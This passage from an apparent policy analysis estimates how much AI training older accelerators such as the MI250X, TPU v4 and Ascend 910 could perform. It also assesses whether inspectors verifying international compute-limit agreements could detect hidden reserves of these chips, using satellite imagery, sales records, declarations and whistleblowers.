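Patel and colleagues could count the 13 million foreign memory stacks because most came from a few large suppliers. Public accounts also showed signs of smuggling. Analysts noticed sudden jumps in the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that they suspected of supplying China. Epoch AI estimated how much memory the extra revenue represented, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, but calls the result highly speculative because the revenue could have had other causes. Such evidence will become scarcer as Chinese companies make more of the memory themselves.

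In March 2025 CSIS identified only one plant in China with a working 7-nanometre production line, SMIC's SN2 in Shanghai. Advanced chip factories are large, so new ones are hard to hide from satellites, but satellite images can't show which products a factory ships. Each new Huawei factory would also be another site to monitor.

TechInsights and the US government have both obtained Ascend chips. Teardowns work well for chips that many customers buy, because some eventually reach an outside laboratory. A state that made chips only for a secret reserve wouldn't sell any. But it would probably use an existing design, because a new one would take years and need its own software. A teardown of the commercial version could then still show the chip's speed and memory, but not how many were in the reserve.

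These traces are good for finding large programmes, but a small one would be too small to detect given the uncertainty. It takes only 51 Ascend 910Bs to exceed Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100-equivalents. At 16 good dies per wafer, that many chips would need four of the tens of thousands of wafers SMIC processes every month.

Even a much larger reserve would be hard to see in production estimates. A state would need about 31,000 910Bs to reach 10,000 H100-equivalents. Making them would take around 2,000 wafers and 125,000 memory stacks, ignoring packaging losses. Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025 from CSIS and from Patel and colleagues differ by 5,000 wafers a month, and the stacks would be about 1% of the foreign stockpile. National totals are too imprecise to reveal a reserve of this size, so anyone looking for one would need evidence about individual chips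 and sites.

For now, the memory shortage means that making chips in secret leaves Huawei with fewer to sell, because every stack of high-bandwidth memory in a hidden chip is one it can't put in a customer's. Epoch AI expects this limit to ease by 2028, when CXMT could devote 100,000 wafers a month to this memory, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. By then the first 910Bs will be old too, and China will be able to make many more accelerators without foreign parts.

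## Calculations for inspectors: how much a hidden reserve could train and whether it would be found

Proposed limits on AI training differ by a factor of a thousand, and whether old chips matter depends largely on which one is chosen. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares that draft with seven other proposals, three of which also set limits: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

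| Proposal | Training ban (FLOP) | Monitoring or licensing starts at (FLOP) | Rule for groups of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ (10²³ for further training of existing models) | 10²² | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ban above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ban above 10²⁰ |

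Turning the formula for available compute around shows which bans old chips could break:

peak speed needed = limit ÷ (utilisation × seconds)

Google achieved 30% utilisation over the whole of its Gopher and PaLM runs. At that rate, a 100-day run (8.64 million seconds) needs about 390 H100-equivalents to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, 3,900 to reach 10²⁵, and 390,000 to reach 10²⁷.

Public records account for about 27,200 H100-equivalents of MI250X chips, and Google's statements imply at least 27,000 more in TPU v4s. If all of these chips trained one model together at 30% utilisation, they would need almost two years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. An inspector enforcing a ban on training runs of that size could more or less ignore old chips. If the ban were set at 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, a small fraction of these chips would be enough to break it.

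The ban on further training of existing models, which has the lower compute threshold, would be the easiest to break. Doing so would take 39 H100-equivalents for 100 days, or about 100 MI250X packages, a fifth of one Frontier cabinet. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have published the weights of many of them.

### Counting totals or listing chips

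Scher and colleagues' rule applies to any set of AI chips that exceeds 16 H100s in either combined speed or combined memory, if the chips share a site, a fast network or a job. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory. Old chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so they reach the memory limit first. Exceeding the speed limit takes 50 of the fastest first-generation Ascend 910s or 42 MI250X packages, but exceeding the memory limit takes only 41 of the Ascends or 11 MI250X packages.

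| Chip | Chips needed to exceed the speed limit | Chips needed to exceed the memory limit | At least a third as fast as an H100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 345 | 81 | No |
| TPU v3 | 129 | 41 | No |
| TPU v4 | 58 | 41 | No |
| MI100 | 86 (bfloat16: 172) | 41 | No |
| MI250X | 42 | 11 | Yes |
| Gaudi 1 | 264 | 41 | No |
| Gaudi 2 | 37 | 14 | Yes |
| Ascend 910, first generation | 50 to 62 | 41 | No |

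The memory limit would also bring two doubtful cases under the rule. A full TPU v2 pod is only about as fast as 12 H100s, but it has 4,096 GB of memory. Spock, Oak Ridge's small MI100 machine, has 4,608 GB, so it would be covered whichever 16-bit format the agreement specified for measuring speed.

Old chips would take longer to train a model than new chips with the same H100-equivalent capacity. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. The MI250X gains no speed from 8-bit arithmetic, and at 30% utilisation, 16 H100-equivalents of MI250X would need 6.7 years.

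Other rules would apply only to certain types of chip. Scher and Thiergart adopt the criteria of American export controls, which are based on a chip's total performance, its performance density and whether it is marketed for data centres. The table's last column shows the effect of an illustrative cut-off at a third of an H100's speed. Only the MI250X and Gaudi 2 are fast enough to count. This cut-off would exempt all first-generation Ascends and TPU v4s, including about 29,000 H100-equivalents at known locations.

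With a list, owners know at once whether they have to declare a chip, and inspectors don't have to add up everything in a building. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, treats exempting older hardware as a political choice that would make an agreement much easier to implement but leave a significant share of AI work ungoverned, at least at first. Exempting gaming chips, which have millions of owners, is more attractive than exempting the eight older accelerators, whose known owners are mostly companies and public laboratories. A list could name these eight chips regardless of their speed.

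### What each type of chip could train

The next table applies the compute formula to a 100-day run. Most rows use a known machine to show the scale, which doesn't imply that its owner would hide it. The 30% utilisation for the TPU v2, MI100 and both Gaudi chips is an assumption, because no long run gives a comparable figure for them. The MI100 row uses the chip's bfloat16 speed.

| Chip | Number of chips | Utilisation | FLOP in 100 days | Chips needed for 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days |
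|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 256 (one pod) | 30% | 3.1 × 10²² | 8,400 |
| TPU v3 | 4,096 (four pods, as for Gopher) | 30% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 3,100 |
| TPU v4 | 98,304 (24 pods) | 30% | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | 1,400 |
| MI100 | 144 (Spock) | 30% | 3.4 × 10²² | 4,200 |
| MI250X | 39,424 (all of Frontier) | 30% | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 1,000 |
| Gaudi 1 | 336 (Voyager) | 30% | 5.2 × 10²² | 6,400 |
| Gaudi 2 | 1,024 (Intel's test cluster) | 30% | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 890 |
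| Ascend 910, first generation | 10,000 (hypothetical) | 20% | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 1,800 |

The calculation for Frontier is

39,424 × (383 × 10¹²) × 0.30 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Using the older count of 37,632 packages gives 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The assumed utilisation matters more than the package count. At roughly 16.5%, the utilisation reached in the largest test on Frontier, the whole machine would perform 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is still more than twice the limit set by the higher of the two bans that old chips could realistically break.

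For the Ascends, the calculation uses the fastest first-generation model:

10,000 × (320 × 10¹²) × 0.20 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This estimate is optimistic for the owner because the 20% comes from an image model, and Huawei's language models ran much less efficiently. The next table shows how the result changes if the chips have the launch speed of 256 trillion FLOP/s.

| Utilisation | Basis | FLOP in 100 days | Days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
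|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Image-model speed test | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 23 |
| 12.5% | CodeGeeX after optimisation | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 36 |
| 3.2% | CodeGeeX, whole run | 7.1 × 10²³ | 141 |
| 2.3% | PanGu-Σ, whole run | 5.1 × 10²³ | 197 |

Even at the lowest utilisation on record, 10,000 first-generation Ascends would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under seven months, so an inspector can't count on poor software to keep such a reserve under a ban at that level. But a reserve that large may not exist. The four best-documented Chinese sites have only about 5,300 to 6,600 of these chips between them, so a reserve of 10,000 would require many that outsiders haven't located.

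Cloud Brain II, the largest known site, has 4,096 chips. It would need about three months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at CodeGeeX's best utilisation, or just under a year at CodeGeeX's average.

### How this compares with recent models

Scher and colleagues estimate that training two near-frontier models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP respectively. The Frontier supercomputer could supply 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about 13 days at 30% utilisation, and the 10,000 Ascends could supply it in about 90 days at 20%. Models from 2026 may have taken much more. If one took 10²⁶ FLOP, a round figure for illustration, Frontier would need about 256 days at 30% utilisation, or 465 days at 16.5%.

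Matching such a model's abilities would be harder than matching its compute. Scher and colleagues attribute progress in AI to better algorithms as well as more computing power, and a state that didn't know a leading developer's methods would get less from the same compute. This comparison also leaves out the compute that developers use for experiments before the main run.

The 10,000 Ascends would fall short of 10²⁶ FLOP by a factor of 18 in 100 days. Better algorithms could close that gap over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) put the gain at about sixfold. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the time needed to close the gap is

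years = log(18) ÷ log(g)

This gives 2.6 years if the annual gain is threefold and 1.6 years if it is sixfold. After that time, the Ascends could in principle train a model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2026.

An old reserve can become more useful even as its chips wear out. If 5% of the chips failed each year while algorithms became three times as efficient, the reserve's effective capacity would still grow 2.85-fold a year. The owner would have to learn the new methods and get them working on old software, which might lack the necessary kernels. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms, partly because inspectors would otherwise have to find ever smaller groups of chips.

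Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days takes 390 H100-equivalents. If training efficiency tripled each year, 43 could produce the same capabilities in that time after two years. If it rose sixfold each year, 11 would be enough, which is fewer than the 16 that the draft allows outside monitored sites.

### What inspectors could see from outside

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three problems: keeping monitored sites within the rules, keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored sites, and finding hidden capacity. Production of most older accelerators has ended, so controls on new chips would do little about them. Whether a reserve of these chips stayed secret would depend on how well inspectors could find hidden capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this part of verification to fail first as limits get lower.

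Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could detect most sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts (MW), if nobody tried to hide them. Below that size, detection gets much harder. Their main evidence comes from a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Four sites are too few to establish a firm lower limit, and they acknowledge relying on a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

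Old chips use more electricity for the same peak speed. A Frontier cabinet draws 309 kilowatts (kW) for about 200 H100-equivalents, or 1.56 kW each. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kW for an H100 with its share of the server. On these figures, a 10 MW site would hold only about 6,400 H100-equivalents of MI250X, so inspectors could detect a somewhat smaller reserve. The difference may be smaller, because Scher and Thiergart estimate 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, or 1.2 kW each.

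The table shows the MI250X equivalent of three site sizes that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss, along with what they expect a satellite to see.

| H100-equivalents | MI250X packages | Power with MI250X | Visible cooling equipment | FLOP in 100 days at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25,800 | 15.6 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for the building's size | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | 2,580 | 1.6 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and hotels | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
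| 100 | 258 | 0.16 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 2.6 × 10²³ |

The older chips' extra power use doesn't help inspectors much at the sizes that matter for the lower bans. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days would take about 1,000 MI250X packages, which would fill two Frontier cabinets and draw around 0.6 MW. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time would take only about 20 cabinets and 6 MW.

The hypothetical 10,000 Ascends would also use less than 10 MW. Huawei rated the chip at 310 watts, so the chips alone would draw 3.1 MW. Adding the same proportion for servers as for H100s brings the total to about 4.4 MW.

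Electricity records are also a poor way to search for small sites, though they could help confirm a suspicion about one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which inspectors could plausibly check one by one. The estimate for those above 0.1 MW is 10,000 to 30,000, and many other businesses also use that much power around the clock.

If a state actively hid its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten wouldn't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They suggest that ownership records could put an upper bound on the total. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. But Epoch's sales estimates leave out the first-generation Ascend 910, the TPU v2 and v3, and many of the MI250X and TPU v4 chips, so this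 bound is of little use for estimating a reserve of older chips.

Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about finding small sites because they would rely on people and records as well as satellites. They aim to register groups of chips above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10, and above 100 by day 100. Groups of 16 to 100 could take two years. A reserve of 390 H100-equivalents might therefore stay unregistered until day 100, by which time it could have finished a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would have good reason to check owners of old accelerators early, even if their groups of chips were small.

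### Applying verification proposals to old chips

Scher and Thiergart give two reasons for tracking chips instead of searching for data centres, and both apply equally to old chips. A site with 5,000 H100s uses only about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. Non-AI work accounts for over 80% of data-centre power use, so a search for data centres would lead inspectors to many irrelevant and sometimes sensitive sites. To track old chips, though, inspectors would have to reconstruct their past movements from records.

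*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, each meant to work without the others. The first uses security features built into chips. The paper's examples of these features are mainly from recent years, so most old accelerators probably lack adequate ones. Two more layers use external devices, one to record data passing between chips and the other to take measurements such as power use. Engineers could add these devices to old machines, but only after inspectors had found the machines.

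The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These don't depend on the chips' age and could reveal a site that inspectors didn't know about. Their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 85 core contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 712 to Google's Gemini. A run on 1,000 old chips would probably need far fewer people. The paper's layers are meant to detect violations involving thousands of high-end chips over several months, and a reserve of 390 H100-equivalents is well below that scale.

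Harack and colleagues conclude that states could use existing hardware to verify some kinds of AI agreement, such as an agreement to pool computing resources for a shared project. They don't think states could verify rules on data-centre computation today, but they expect this to be possible after five years of serious effort. External devices are the more promising route for old chips because they could be ready within months and wouldn't require new accelerators.

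The chip registry that Harack and colleagues propose would also work for old hardware. Modern chips can identify themselves with a secret digital key, but for a registry based on occasional inspections, they suggest that adhesive glitter and photographs might be enough. Each patch has a random pattern that is hard to copy, so an inspector could recognise the same chip a year later, whether it is a TPU v2 or an H100.

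Old chips are a problem even after their owner declares them. Koopmanschap and Barten are confident about controlling monitored sites partly because they exclude legacy and general-purpose chips without built-in security. They consider it an open question whether external measures could cover every such chip. Inspectors could still use cameras and power readings, and if those were inadequate, they could insist on switching the machine off. That would be safe, but scientists would lose the use of Frontier or LUMI, so their governments might resist including old chips in an agreement.

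### Can verification work for chips sold before tracking began?

The main objection to all these plans is that nobody tracked the old chips from the factory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concedes that existing chips "would be a challenge" but suggests that verifiers could trace many of them retrospectively, though they would have to combine several methods.

**Opening declarations.** Scher and colleagues would give each state 120 days to submit a register of its covered chips, including their type, number, location and, where available, serial numbers. A declaration gives inspectors specific claims to check, and any unlisted machine found later is clear evidence of a violation. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that self-reporting doesn't replace external oversight.

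The draft treats broken, surplus and retired chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. It also bans salvaging or reselling their parts without permission. These rules are especially important for old accelerators because their owners will soon replace many of them. The rules would cover all of Frontier's cabinets after the machine retires, including any the government wanted to auction.

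**Factory and sales records.** Scher and colleagues propose collecting sales records for "the previous few years". For old chips, that period would have to reach back to 2019 for the first Ascend 910 and 2017 for the TPU v2. Inspectors could then choose serial numbers at random and ask to see each chip or proof of its destruction. If a fraction f of all the chips is missing, the chance that a sample of n chips includes at least one missing chip is

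1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 5% of chips missing, a sample of 60 gives a 95% chance of noticing. With 1% missing, it takes about 300.

It is harder to work out why a chip is missing, because owners had no duty to keep proof of destruction before the agreement. If 5% of chips failed each year and their owners threw them away, about a quarter would be gone after six years, and a sample of 60 would include about 16 missing chips even if nobody had cheated. Inspectors would therefore need to look for patterns in the losses. Ordinary failures should affect most owners and leave gaps scattered across many servers. If a customer's whole order were missing, that would justify a visit.

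This method also depends on who keeps the records. AMD could provide serial numbers for MI250X chips in other countries. For the first-generation Ascend, TSMC knows how many dies it made, but Huawei would have the records of finished chips and their buyers. TSMC's total would limit how many chips Huawei could plausibly leave out, but it wouldn't show where any of them are.

**Inspections.** Inspectors can confirm whether a suspected building contains AI chips by visiting it. The draft would let states request challenge inspections of suspicious sites, but an executive council would have to approve them. The council would initially consist of the United States and China and make these decisions by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would be suspicious, but the other side still wouldn't know how many chips were there.

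**Outside measurement and whistleblowers.** Power readings can show whether a declared machine is doing more work than its owner admits. This matters for old supercomputers, which could do undeclared training between legitimate scientific jobs. Whistleblowers are more useful for finding undeclared machines. Old accelerators need spare parts and engineers who know outdated software, so even a small reserve would involve some people outside the training team who might report it.

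These methods work best together because they have different weaknesses. A false declaration might match a state's electricity records but not AMD's sales records. The methods are less independent when one government controls the owner, the chipmaker and the electricity company, as could happen in China. Inspectors would then have to rely on foreign intelligence and whistleblowers for much of their assurance.

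### The four conditions, chip by chip

The table judges each chip by the four conditions for a hidden reserve.

| Chip | Do they exist in working order? | Who controls them? | Can they train a useful model? | Could verifiers miss them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 and v3 | Yes, number unknown | Google, under US jurisdiction | v3 yes, v2 unproven | Yes, if Google's inventory is incomplete |
| TPU v4 | At least 98,000 deployed | Google, under US jurisdiction | Yes | Yes, if Google's inventory is incomplete |
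| MI100 | Few in public records | Their buyers | Unproven for large models | Yes, but there may be few to find |
| MI250X | About 70,200 in known machines, perhaps 29,000 elsewhere | Governments and companies, mainly in the US, Italy and Finland | Yes | Not the large machines, but possibly the rest |
| Gaudi 1 | Hundreds in known places, plus Amazon's | Amazon and a few laboratories | Unproven for large models | Yes, but a useful reserve would need thousands |
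| Gaudi 2 | Thousands, perhaps tens of thousands | Intel and private buyers, possibly some in China | Yes, at least a 7-billion-parameter model | Yes |
| Ascend 910, first generation | Over 5,000 in known sites, total unknown | Mostly Chinese public bodies | Yes, but slowly | Yes, outside the advertised centres |

The TPU v4 offers the most computing power of any chip here, but only the United States could realistically use it for a reserve. Inspectors could check Google's inventory against Broadcom's and TSMC's records, although those records would show only how many chips were made, not how many still work.

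The well-documented MI250X machines are poor candidates for a secret reserve. The estimated 29,000 chips that don't match any known machine are a more serious concern. If a tenth of them were in one undeclared place, they could perform 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation. Inspectors could probably use AMD's customer records to find out quickly where most of the 29,000 went.

Gaudi 2 is fast, and public records on it are very sparse. Fewer than 900 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation, though no published run shows that they can sustain that rate on a large model. Inspectors would want Intel's records of deliveries to China in 2023 and of what happened to the stock it wrote off. Gaudi 1 and the MI100 deserve less attention, because a reserve would need thousands of them and neither is publicly known to have trained a large language model.

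For a state other than the United States, the first-generation Ascend 910 comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Chinese public bodies already control many of these chips, three large training runs show that they work, and the total number is unknown. They train models slowly because their utilisation is low, but 1,800 chips at 20% utilisation, or about 14,000 at CodeGeeX's average, would be enough to reach a ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days.
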